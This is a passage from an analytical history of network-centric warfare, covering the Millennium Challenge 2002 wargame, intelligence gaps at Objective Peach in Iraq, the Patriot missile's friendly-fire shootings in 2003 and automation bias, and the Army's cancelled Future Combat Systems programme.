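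Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force, Red. Blue was good at intercepting electronic signals, so Van Riper produced few of them. By his later account, he sent orders by motorcycle courier and used lights instead of radio to launch aircraft. Early in the exercise he struck first, attacking Blue's fleet with a large salvo of missiles and with small boats. The fleet consisted of 16 warships and amphibious vessels, according to OODA Loop.

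A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare assessed the damage and concluded that Blue had lost major warships and four amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper's report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), states that the controllers chose this number to leave Blue with the minimum it needed to continue. The report, which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, also reveals that a fault in the simulation had helped Red by preventing some of Blue's defensive missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The naval officer therefore removed every hit by an air-launched missile and found that Blue would have lost only one ship fewer.

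The command had good reasons to restore the fleet. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that leaving the destroyed force idle would have wasted the remaining days of the experiment. Live troops were waiting to take part, and the services could spare them only briefly because of operations in Afghanistan. *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a blog sympathetic to the command, adds that the fleet was mostly defenceless and would not normally have been where Red found it.

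Van Riper's more serious complaint was about what happened after the restart. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed him and gave Red's staff instructions, including which air-defence radars to leave on. The director's reason was that Blue had not yet prepared the way for its landings, which had to match the live troops' schedule. Red could not start major attacks at night, but one version of the rules allowed Blue to. Blue's ships also fired 67 more missile interceptors than the Navy could have owned by 2007. Van Riper called the result a scripted exercise. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* notes that the command's review acknowledged the limits on free play, and that Blue still failed to achieve all its goals.

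Kernan answered in a briefing that September, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He described Red as freethinking but "not unconstrained", since no exercise has unlimited time or troops. He put forward only two of the four main concepts for adoption. He held back the enemy database, among others, because the software it needed did not yet exist. Communications for senior officers had worked very well. The Blue commander stayed in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders while flying across the country, and lost contact for only about 15 minutes as he moved from his aircraft to a ship.

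Once the controllers had overruled Red's commander, the exercise could no longer show that Blue's methods would beat an opponent who adapted. Red's surprise attack also does not prove that a networked fleet would lose to couriers and small boats, because it was a single attack in a flawed simulation. The invasion of Iraq began seven months after the exercise.

### What front-line units could see in Iraq

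The most popular part of the network in Iraq was Blue Force Tracking, a simple system consisting of a satellite-navigation receiver, a satellite link and a screen. The Army had installed it in more than a thousand vehicles and helicopters. Each set transmitted its position every few minutes and showed the others as blue symbols on a map. Crews could also exchange short text messages. The system kept working on the move and over long distances because it used satellites and sent very little data. It helped units find their way through sandstorms and showed commanders where their own forces were. It could not detect Iraqi units, which appeared as red symbols only if somebody had seen them and entered their position.

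Information about the enemy often failed to reach the units about to fight. The best-known case is Objective Peach, the code name of a bridge over the Euphrates about 30 kilometres south-west of Baghdad. Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's armoured battalion captured the bridge on 2 April 2003. In *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (*Technology Review*, 2004), Marcone told the journalist David Talbot that he had received no information about what was defending it. That night he learned from one intercepted message that a single Iraqi brigade was coming from the airport.

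Three brigades attacked at about three in the morning, from three directions.

| | American | Iraqi |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | about 1,000 | 5,000–10,000 |
| Tanks | 30 | 25–30 |
| Other armoured vehicles | 14 Bradley fighting vehicles | 70–80 personnel carriers |

Marcone's battalion held the bridge. The Iraqi figures are estimates from a night battle and may be too high, but three brigades came when the message had led him to expect one. Large tank formations are also the kind of target that airborne sensors find most easily.

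Marcone acknowledged that someone above him might have known. Walter Perry, a RAND researcher studying the campaign, told Talbot that the problem was widespread. Headquarters at division level and above, which command 10,000 soldiers or more, had an adequate view of the battlefield. Front-line Army and Marine commanders said theirs was terrible.

The main cause was the radio equipment. Images and detailed intelligence travelled over a microwave relay system that the Army had designed for a war in Europe. Its relays had to be stationary and within sight of one another, but the columns heading for Baghdad were moving fast and spreading over hundreds of kilometres. A unit that wanted the data had to stop, and in three cases Iraqi forces attacked vehicles that had halted to receive intelligence about Iraqi positions. Large headquarters stayed in one place and had better connections. In the same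 year, Giffin and Reid predicted that armed forces would build their networks mainly for central controllers rather than for the people fighting.

The theory therefore failed at its first step for many units in contact with the enemy. Better sensors would not have helped Marcone much, because headquarters could not get the data to his tank.

### Brittle networks

Marcone could fight without the network because his battalion had heavy tanks, trained crews, artillery and air support. Some advocates wanted future units to be lighter and more specialised, relying on help summoned through the network when they met something they could not handle. In *Caught in the Net*, Mukunda and Troy (2009) argue that such a force could be brittle and compare it with the banks in the 2008 financial crisis.

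A specialised unit performs its one task better than a general-purpose unit of the same cost, but it has little in reserve if the task changes or the help it relies on does not come. A bank that borrows to invest takes a similar risk. It makes more profit when its forecast is right and has less margin when it is wrong. Mukunda and Troy report that American investment banks could borrow up to 12 dollars for each dollar of their own before a rule change in 2004, and as many as 40 afterwards. At the old limit, a fall of about 8 per cent in the value of its investments would use up all of a bank's own money, and at the new limit a fall of 2.4 per cent would do so.

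When the bank Lehman Brothers failed, one investment fund lost $785 million. Investors in similar funds panicked, and within a week the credit available to banks had shrunk by about $1 trillion. No one had foreseen this sequence because no one understood all the connections through which the damage spread.

A network can also spread a mistake while working properly, because an error entered once appears on every screen. Before the financial crisis, investors trusted the top ratings that agencies gave bundles of risky mortgages, and many did not look at the mortgages themselves. Mukunda and Troy fear that commanders will trust the symbols on a screen in the same way. A detailed digital map looks complete, whereas miniature tanks on a sand table are obviously a simplification.

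Mukunda and Troy argue by analogy and give no example of a military network collapsing in this way. Soldiers who lose a data link do not set off the equivalent of a bank run on other units. The analogy fits best where units have given up the means to fight alone, because only then does one failure leave the others helpless. The Army had given up very little of that ability by 2003, so Iraq was a mild test of whether networks make forces brittle. Mukunda and Troy would have the Pentagon keep its networks, but train users to recognise when they are outside the conditions the designers had in mind.

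### How much of the victory was due to the network

Defenders of the theory could point out that American forces reached central Baghdad in three weeks, with a much smaller ground force than the coalition had used to liberate Kuwait in 1991. AFCEA, an association for military communications, called the operation unrivalled in history for speed and precision and partly credited new ways of sharing intelligence. Cebrowski, who by then ran the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, wrote in the office's publication *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare* that Iraq and Afghanistan showed encouraging progress. Critics replied that older equipment had won the war.

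Stephen Biddle, a defence analyst who led a study of the campaign for the Army War College, asked why coalition losses were so low. If better information had been decisive, American forces should have found most of their opponents early and destroyed them from a distance. Many Iraqis did die or desert under air attack, but others survived to fight at close range, especially in the towns. Biddle argued that the Americans won those fights because of the combination of their advanced weapons and training with very poor Iraqi skills. Iraqi soldiers prepared their positions badly and shot inaccurately, and their commanders left intact many bridges whose destruction would have slowed the advance. On 5 April an American armoured column drove into Baghdad through heavy fire from rocket-propelled grenades, which hit many of its vehicles, but it lost only one tank. A column of lighter vehicles would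 probably have suffered far more, even with the same data links.

Biddle's conclusion depends on an untestable judgement about how a more competent army would have fared. The network also still deserves a real share of the credit, because commanders in a fast advance need to know where their own units are, and aircrews need to know what to bomb. But the conclusion fits the evidence from Objective Peach, where a battalion that received no warning from the network still defeated a much larger force.

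The quick victory also came against the kind of opponent that best suited the theory, a conventional army with tanks and headquarters. The insurgency that followed was the kind Barnett had expected American forces to face. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* argues that network-centric warfare "didn't exactly fail", but that its advocates had too simple an idea of what it means to dominate information. The insurgents lived among civilians, and American units sometimes had too much data about them and sometimes too little.

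## The Patriot missile's friendly-fire shootings in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot's computer classified whatever the radar detected, and in one mode it could fire without waiting for a soldier's approval. The Army had gradually let the computer replace operators' own judgement of what was in the sky.

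### How Patriot identified a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control van with a small crew. A battalion headquarters coordinates the batteries, and an Air Force controller normally decides whether they may fire. In March 2003 a battery could also fire on its own authority in self-defence. Identifying a radar target took four steps.

1. The radar measured an object's position again and again, and the computer joined the measurements into a track.
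2. The computer compared the track with the flight profiles of known threats. A ballistic missile climbs in a high arc and falls steeply. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals, heads for the battery itself.
3. The battery sent an electronic query known as IFF, for "identification friend or foe". Equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4.
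4. The computer put a symbol for the object on the crew's screen. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fired only if an operator approved. In automatic mode, it fired unless an operator stopped it.

Although a correct reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, getting no reply is poor evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment also fails to reply.

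In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley recalls an engineer telling him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, considered the logic too brittle for lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use automatic mode.

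In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came in too fast for an operator to handle each step, so crews switched Patriot to automatic. Analysts disputed how many Scuds it stopped, but the Army came out of the war more confident in the system. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, but by his account it had no effect.

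### Three incidents in eleven days

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado bomber was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, its track matched the Patriot system's profile for an anti-radiation missile, and one Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired, as the rules allowed, and killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

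The crew had little time to ask anyone else before deciding. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, puts the time at about one minute. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its soldiers, puts it at less than ten seconds.

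Two days later, an American F-16 pilot received a cockpit warning that a radar had locked on to him. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, but it belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. The warning was accurate but could not identify whose radar it was. A television reporter with the battery, whose account the AI Incident Database reproduces, thought that Iraqi mortars were attacking. His station also reported that Patriot crews had sometimes seen incoming ballistic missiles on their screens that did not exist.

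After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby, so Patriot could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he flew back to his aircraft carrier after a mission near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home, he had named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns.

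The published accounts of his death differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the account of Central Command, which ran the war. In that account, one battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told its headquarters, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also reported a missile. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the headquarters ordered two launches.

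According to Hawley, radar interference caused a false track, and the officer in charge at the headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The Patriot's sensor searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found White's aircraft instead.

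The two accounts may describe the same error. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that neighbouring Patriot radars following one aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" resembling ballistic missiles. If that happened here, the second battery's report was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because both reports had the same cause. The accounts still differ on whether the headquarters meant to fire and on what happened afterward. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, while a Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

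### What the inquiries found

The British board investigated the Tornado's loss, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the campaign. Neither blamed crew carelessness. Central Command also found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

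The British board thought that the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was far too broad. Programmers had based it on the many types available worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have. Hawley reports that operational tests before the war had already shown the Army that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but later software did not fully correct the fault and instructors did not teach crews about it.

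Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have caught the mistake, but the board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. A working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shooting. Mode 1 might also have prevented it, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The Defense Science Board task force found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

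The battery that shot down the Tornado also had little outside information. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board believed the crew would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly with a wider view of the airspace. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, the Air Force's radar aircraft and the Navy's ships could not reliably share their tracks or match those that belonged to the same object. As at Objective Peach, information held elsewhere in the force did not reach the people who needed it.

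Training made crews less likely to question what they saw. It taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised against generic threats more than they practised spotting false alarms. The British board judged that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### Why rare targets produce false alarms

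Even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms if real targets are rare enough. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, compared with about 41,000 coalition sorties. It put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, though these figures give about 4,600 to 1.

Suppose that the computer recognises all nine missiles and mistakes only one friendly sortie in a thousand for a missile. It would then raise 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so 82 per cent of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

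| Friendly sorties mistaken for missiles | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 18% |

The last row matches the nine missiles and two friendly aircraft that American batteries shot at. The true false-alarm rate must have been higher, because crews also saw false targets that they did not fire at.

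Counting by sortie also understates how many chances there were for a mistake. About 60 batteries were in the field, and several could track the same aircraft. If each battery had observed each sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and two shootings would be fewer than one per million. Many aircraft never came within range of most batteries, but the Defense Science Board also put the number of possible observations in the millions.

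The same computer would deserve much more trust in a war with many enemy missiles. In an attack by 500 missiles, with 1,000 friendly sorties in the air, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce one false alarm for every 500 true ones. Patriot's designers and trainers had prepared for a war more like that. In Iraq, the coalition soon controlled the air, and Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that most of the aircraft the batteries detected were allied. The classification rules and the crews' trust in them did not change accordingly.

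### Supervising a machine

After the war, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that any crew can do this reliably.

He argues that automation changes operators' jobs and often makes them harder. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and step in when it fails. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites research showing that even motivated people struggle to watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators who are only watching also lose track of the wider situation and need time to catch up before they can make a sensible decision.

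Over the longer term, automation erodes operators' skill. Operators who seldom identify targets themselves get worse at it, yet the cases left to them are the ones the computer handles badly. Simulators help only partly, because it is hard to train for extreme situations that nobody has foreseen. More automation can therefore require more training, but the Army had provided less. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

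Hawley also found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead operators to miss problems because they stop looking for them, or to follow a recommendation despite evidence against it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of the Aegis air-defence system, finds that an organisation's doctrine and training can encourage the bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note the same concern about AI decision aids, including those American forces have used in the war against Iran.

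Hawley had warned against automatic mode for years, so he had an interest in being proved right. But the British board and the Defense Science Board both criticised the same habit of trusting the system. Better crews might not have saved the Tornado, though. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer, and gives more weight to how the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the software. Soldiers tried it only when it was nearly finished, and by then major changes were too expensive. Hawley largely agrees about the development process. The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited, but they had a strong reason to fire because they believed a missile was about to hit them.

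### The case for automatic fire

Patriot also did the job the Army had sent it to do. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them hurt anyone. The Defense Science Board rated eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and called the missile defence a "substantial success". The test could have been harder, since Iraq fired no Scuds, and *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reports that Patriot could not deal with low-flying cruise missiles.

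Failing to intercept a missile can kill many people. In 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers after a timing error in Patriot's software. Patriot's mistaken shootings in 2003 killed three people. Slower human control would have made misses more likely. Hawley himself accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against a large missile attack, which would overwhelm operators who tried to approve each shot.

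People with more time also make mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a Navy cruiser, had about four minutes to assess an Iranian airliner before shooting it down. Several of them wrongly reported that it was descending. One explanation is that they misread its decreasing distance from the ship as decreasing altitude, so a poor display may have contributed to the mistake.

The argument for firing quickly is much stronger for ballistic missiles than for the shot that destroyed the Tornado. All nine successful engagements were against ballistic missiles, so the Army could have narrowed its definition of an anti-radiation missile, or required more evidence before firing at one, without losing any of them. The F/A-18 is a harder case because the false track looked like the kind of target that Patriot did need to fire at quickly.

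### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They then needed specific permission for each shot, and there is often too little time to get it before a ballistic missile hits. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction might have done. A similar restriction was still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

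The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted a repaired Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for Patriot's operators. It also advised the Army to maintain Patriot and gradually add parts of its intended successor, MEADS, as engineers developed and proved them, rather than replace Patriot early.

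The Army rewrote Patriot's software and tried out a larger command post, so that two people in a van would no longer make the decision to fire alone. When troops tested both in 2006, friendly-fire shootings and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", Hawley reports. The request to release the software mostly omitted these problems.

By 2017 the Army had added checks before firing, and instructors were teaching crews to question the computer's classification. But training courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before mastering this one. In operational tests of new software, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes, especially when something unexpected happened.

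## Future Combat Systems: trading armour for information

In April 2003, an American armoured battalion at Objective Peach was attacked with almost no warning. It held off the attack largely because it had heavy tanks. Six weeks later, the Army began full development of vehicles that would replace such tanks and weigh about a third as much. The programme, Future Combat Systems, was the largest the Army had attempted. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2009, before any brigade had received the new vehicles.

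The fullest account is RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), which the Army commissioned after the cancellation. The researchers had access to internal documents and interviewed Army officials and contractors.

### Why the Army wanted lighter vehicles

For decades, the Army's heavy units had the firepower to win but took too long to arrive, while its light units arrived quickly but lacked firepower. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the Army needed six months to build up its forces. In 1999 it spent two months preparing a task force for the war over Kosovo and never sent a unit into combat. General Eric Shinseki became the Army's chief of staff less than two weeks after that war ended, when many Army leaders feared the service was losing its relevance.

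In a speech that October, Shinseki promised an Army that could put a brigade anywhere in the world in 96 hours, a division in 120 hours and five divisions in 30 days. New armoured vehicles might weigh 50 to 70 per cent less than existing ones.

The Army then split its plans into three parts. It would maintain its existing tanks and carriers until the future force replaced them. It would quickly buy an interim vehicle, the eight-wheeled Stryker, based on a Canadian design already in production. Future Combat Systems would supply the future force. To free up money for the two new projects, the Army left upgrades to its existing equipment $14 billion short in the 2002 budget.

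### What a brigade was to contain

The original plan had 18 kinds of equipment plus a network. The Army later added the soldier to the list.

| Group | Equipment |
|---|---|
| Eight manned vehicles | Tank, infantry carrier, cannon, mortar, command post, scout, ambulance, repair vehicle |
| Four drones | One class each for small units up to the whole brigade |
| Three ground robots | An armed robot, a carrier and mine-clearing robot, a small robot for searching dangerous places |
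| Three unattended systems | A missile launcher in a box, remotely controlled munitions, ground sensors |

The manned vehicles were to replace existing tanks, infantry carriers and self-propelled howitzers. The Army planned to equip 15 brigades, about a third of its active force. It estimated that equipping each brigade would cost $8.0 billion, compared with $2.2 billion for an existing heavy brigade.

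Because the vehicles would share many parts, supporters expected lower running costs to recover some of the difference. Within the Army, the programme office estimated that a new brigade would cost 11 per cent less to run than a heavy one, but the cost office estimated that it would cost 21 per cent more.

### How a light vehicle was supposed to survive

The new vehicles had to fit inside a C-130, a transport aircraft that can land on short, unpaved runways and carries about 20 tons. An M1 Abrams tank weighs more than 60 tons, much of it armour. The Army planned three layers of protection for the crews of the lighter vehicles.

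1. Sensors and the network would show crews where the enemy was, so that they could fire first from a safe distance.
2. If the enemy did fire, an active protection system on the vehicle would detect the incoming rocket or missile and destroy it in flight.
3. Light armour would stop whatever got through.

The first layer of protection, better information, had to prevent most of the enemy's shots. Suppose an enemy would otherwise fire 100 shots. If better information prevents 80 of them and active protection stops three-quarters of the rest, five shots hit. If the enemy hides well and information prevents only 20 shots, the same active protection lets 20 through. The crews then take four times as many hits, in vehicles with much less armour than a tank.

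Future Combat Systems was the most ambitious form of network-centric warfare. The F-15s in the Air Force's trials had gained a data link and kept everything else, whereas Army crews would give up armour in exchange for the network.

### From wargame to requirement

The plan grew out of a series of Army wargames that began in 1997, most of them set between 2015 and 2025. Their purpose was to identify problems with new ideas. RAND found that the Army came to treat them as proof that the ideas worked, although the games rested on assumptions that nobody had tested:

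- The enemy would nearly always be a well-armed state invading a neighbour. Only one of the early games, set in Indonesia, involved an insurgency.
- Political leaders would be willing to send large ground forces into a crisis almost immediately.
- Even small units would know where most of the enemy was.
- Hundreds of large aircraft that could take off vertically would carry armoured vehicles around the battlefield, and someone would find or suppress the air defences in their way.

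The players took these conditions as given, so winning a game could not show that they were realistic. The aircraft did not exist. The nearest equivalent, the Marine Corps' V-22, could lift about 5 tons vertically, and the Army eventually needed about 30. Planners used the C-130 as a temporary stand-in. In October 2002 the Army dropped the new aircraft from its long-term spending plans but kept the C-130 limit.

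By then the limit had become very hard to change. In January 2000, three months after Shinseki's speech, the programme manager told companies that fitting in a C-130 was the only requirement they could not trade for something else. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran the first phase with the Army, soon added a second fixed requirement, that the vehicles weigh less than 20 tons when ready for combat.

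Former officials told RAND that nobody had validated the 96-hour goal before Shinseki announced it or immediately afterwards. In 2001, RAND calculated that the Air Force's larger transports could not meet the goal alone, which in theory made C-130s essential to the plan. The Army also found sending light vehicles from Washington state to Afghanistan significantly faster by sea than by air. In 2009 the Congressional Budget Office concluded that even the Army's lightest brigades could not reach remote places in 96 hours, so the Army would probably have given up armour without achieving the speed it wanted.

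Some leaders also wanted to keep the C-130 limit because it would force engineers to save weight. Lieutenant General Joseph Yakovac, who managed the programme from 2001 to 2003, later called it a "stretch goal" and said nobody had meant the vehicle to fly in a C-130, at least in one piece. Lighter vehicles could cross more bridges and would need fewer supplies, and three might fit in a larger C-17 transport. This rationale was reasonable, but it was never part of the official strategy. Some of the officers writing the requirements insisted for years that they needed the C-130 to move units around a theatre of war.

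Engineers therefore had to treat the weight limit as a strict requirement. As the designs grew heavier, the Army kept a 19-ton limit for a stripped-down version to be carried by air and repeatedly raised the permitted weight of the fully equipped vehicle. By 2005 Shinseki's successor, General Peter Schoomaker, had set a target of 24 tons. Crews would have had to finish preparing their vehicles after landing, although the original concept required the vehicles to arrive ready to fight.

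### Less time and unwelcome advice

The program originally had until 2006 to reach Milestone B, the start of full engineering development. In September 2001, Army leaders considered moving the date to 2003 so that the first units would be ready by 2010, and the Army soon adopted the faster schedule. This halved the time for writing concepts and requirements, and the Army did not analyse whether most requirements were technically feasible until after Milestone B.

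The haste also made compromises harder. The Army had made one office responsible for the whole brigade's requirements, but Army branches such as the artillery added detailed demands for their own equipment, and the office often kept them. This left engineers little freedom to accept a less capable vehicle when doing so would improve the brigade as a whole. Senior officers had also promoted the programme's goals so widely to Congress and the public that they found it embarrassing to lower them.

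The Army received both warnings and encouragement. Frank Fernandez, the director of DARPA, publicly described the programme as high-risk in 2000, when the schedule was still three years longer. Experts advised against setting the weight limit so close to the most a C-130 could carry. Before Milestone B, GAO suggested dividing the programme into smaller parts, allowing more time or demonstrating more of the technology first. The Army Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, was more encouraging. It had found that the technology would be largely available for development to start in 2006, but the Army started in 2003.

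RAND concluded that the programme's two most important capabilities, fitting in a C-130 and supplying troops with intelligence in real time, had the weakest technical basis. The C-130 limit determined how much armour the Army would give up, and the intelligence was meant to replace that armour.

### Six years of development

The Pentagon approved Milestone B in May 2003. GAO published the Army's ratings of the programme's critical technologies.

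| Technology readiness level | Start, 2003 | August 2006 | July 2007 | January 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or higher | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 | 34 | 30 | 37 |
| 5 or lower | 42 | 11 | 12 | 4 |

At the start, 42 of the 52 technologies were below level 6, the Army's minimum. After nearly six years, four of the remaining 44 were still below it, and only three had reached GAO's standard of level 7. Some of the improvement came from the Army removing technologies from the list. Independent reviewers had not yet confirmed 13 of the level 6 ratings, and in 2007 they had lowered one of the Army's earlier ratings.

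The armour and active protection were among the technologies behind schedule. The Army had only recently rated its first version of the light armour at level 6, and intended to use it only on prototypes. Engineers doubted that the second version would meet the weight limit, and the version for the first production vehicles was not due to reach level 6 until 2012. The Army had tested active protection against short-range threats such as rocket-propelled grenades, but had postponed a demonstration against long-range anti-tank missiles until 2011 or 2012.

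The network was also years from completion. By March 2009, the Army had simulated a brigade seeing and acting before the enemy did, but it had never attempted anything close to a field demonstration of this.

GAO compared the estimates at the start with those in 2009, adjusting both for inflation.

| | 2003 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $20.9 billion | $29.0 billion |
| Procurement | $68.2 billion | $129.3 billion |
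| Total, including other costs | $89.8 billion | $159.3 billion |
| Time from Milestone B to first usable unit | 7.5 years | 12.25 years |

The total rose by 77 per cent and the time by 63 per cent. Some of this growth came from added equipment rather than forecasting error. To save money, the Army had begun Milestone B with only 14 of the 18 kinds of equipment, and it restored the other four in a restructuring that began in 2004. The programme office attributed at least 90 per cent of the cost increase in that restructuring to the Army's changes. But when the Army cut the list back to 14 in 2007, the estimated cost barely fell. GAO reported that independent estimates that year ranged from $203 billion to nearly $234 billion, while the Army's own was just over $160 billion.

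By the time of the cancellation, the Army had spent about $18 billion by GAO's estimate and about $14 billion by RAND's.

### Boeing as the Army's partner

The Army's own staff usually oversaw a contractor for each vehicle, but in 2002 DARPA and the Army hired Boeing, working with Science Applications International Corporation, as "lead systems integrator" for the programme. Boeing helped to write the requirements, designed the overall system and chose the companies that would build the main parts. The Army kept the final say over Boeing's choices.

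Army officials said they lacked the people and the flexibility to run such a complex programme through the normal process on Shinseki's schedule, and the shortage was real. Making one company responsible for the whole brigade could also, in principle, prevent integration failures. RAND judged that Boeing generally did what the Army had hired it to do and brought in some of the industry's best engineers.

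The arrangement made it harder for the Army to judge the work independently. Boeing was developing two important pieces of software for the system it was managing, and the Army had too few technical experts of its own to check everything.

The contract also gave the Army little leverage. The Army paid much of Boeing's incentive fee early and tied payments to completing scheduled events rather than to how well the equipment performed. Army staff shared in so many decisions that Boeing could plausibly blame the government for almost any shortfall. But fixing these weaknesses in supervision would not have made a 20-ton vehicle as safe as a tank.

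### What Iraq showed about the bargain

Congress had ordered the Pentagon to decide in 2009 whether to continue the programme. Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed cancelling the vehicles on 6 April, before the formal review, and the Pentagon formally ended the programme on 23 June.

Gates objected to the contract's fees and to the vehicles. The designers had expected information to compensate for thinner armour, and he thought this ignored what troops had learned from close combat and insurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan. The plans also had no role for the MRAP, a truck heavily protected against roadside bombs, on which the Pentagon had spent $25 billion.

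A roadside bomb defeats the first two layers of protection. Sensors may detect a man digging beside a road without revealing that he is an insurgent, and active protection is useless against the bomb because there is no missile to intercept. That leaves only the armour, which the Army had planned to reduce. In a town, a crew may learn where an enemy is only when he fires a rocket from a nearby window. RAND concluded that no tactical intelligence achievable at the time could substitute for physical protection.

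The Army recognised early that it might have to fight insurgents, but it assumed that the qualities that would win a conventional war, such as speed, precision and good information, would work equally well against them. As losses to roadside bombs grew, the programme's official threat assessments still did not treat the bombs as a first priority. The Army eventually ordered V-shaped hulls, which deflect a blast from below, but outside the normal requirements process.

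After the cancellation, an Army task force re-examined the programme's assumptions and found that the Army could no longer count on networks to keep vehicles safe. The Army acknowledged that exchanging heavy armour for better information was not the best trade "for the way it now has to fight", in GAO's words.

That conclusion leaves open whether trading armour for information might have worked against a conventional army in open country. No Future Combat Systems vehicle fought in Iraq, so the evidence came from other vehicles. The Army had not demonstrated the concept under the conditions that suited it either. Even without the insurgency, the programme would have been late, expensive and short of working technology.

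### What survived

Overall, RAND judged that the Army's intent had been "largely correct" but that the execution faced far too many challenges. The Army did need to move forces faster. RAND also praised the attempt to design a brigade as a whole instead of buying vehicles separately and connecting them afterwards, as is usual. This verdict looks generous given the study's own evidence about the 96-hour goal and the C-130, because both were part of the concept from the beginning.

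Some equipment outlived the programme. In December 2009 the Pentagon approved limited production of small robots, drones, ground sensors and other items for one infantry brigade. It acknowledged that the equipment was immature and unreliable but wanted to help troops at war. By 2012 only a few of these items were still in development.

The Stryker did much better than Future Combat Systems. The Army signed the contract in November 2000 and sent the first Stryker brigade to Iraq three years later. By the time of RAND's study, it had nearly 3,000 Strykers. RAND attributed the smoother progress to the choice of an existing design. The comparison is limited because the Stryker was a much simpler project and did not have to do a tank's job. But the Stryker gave the Army a useful medium-weight force without depending on a dozen inventions.

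### The old tanks were still there

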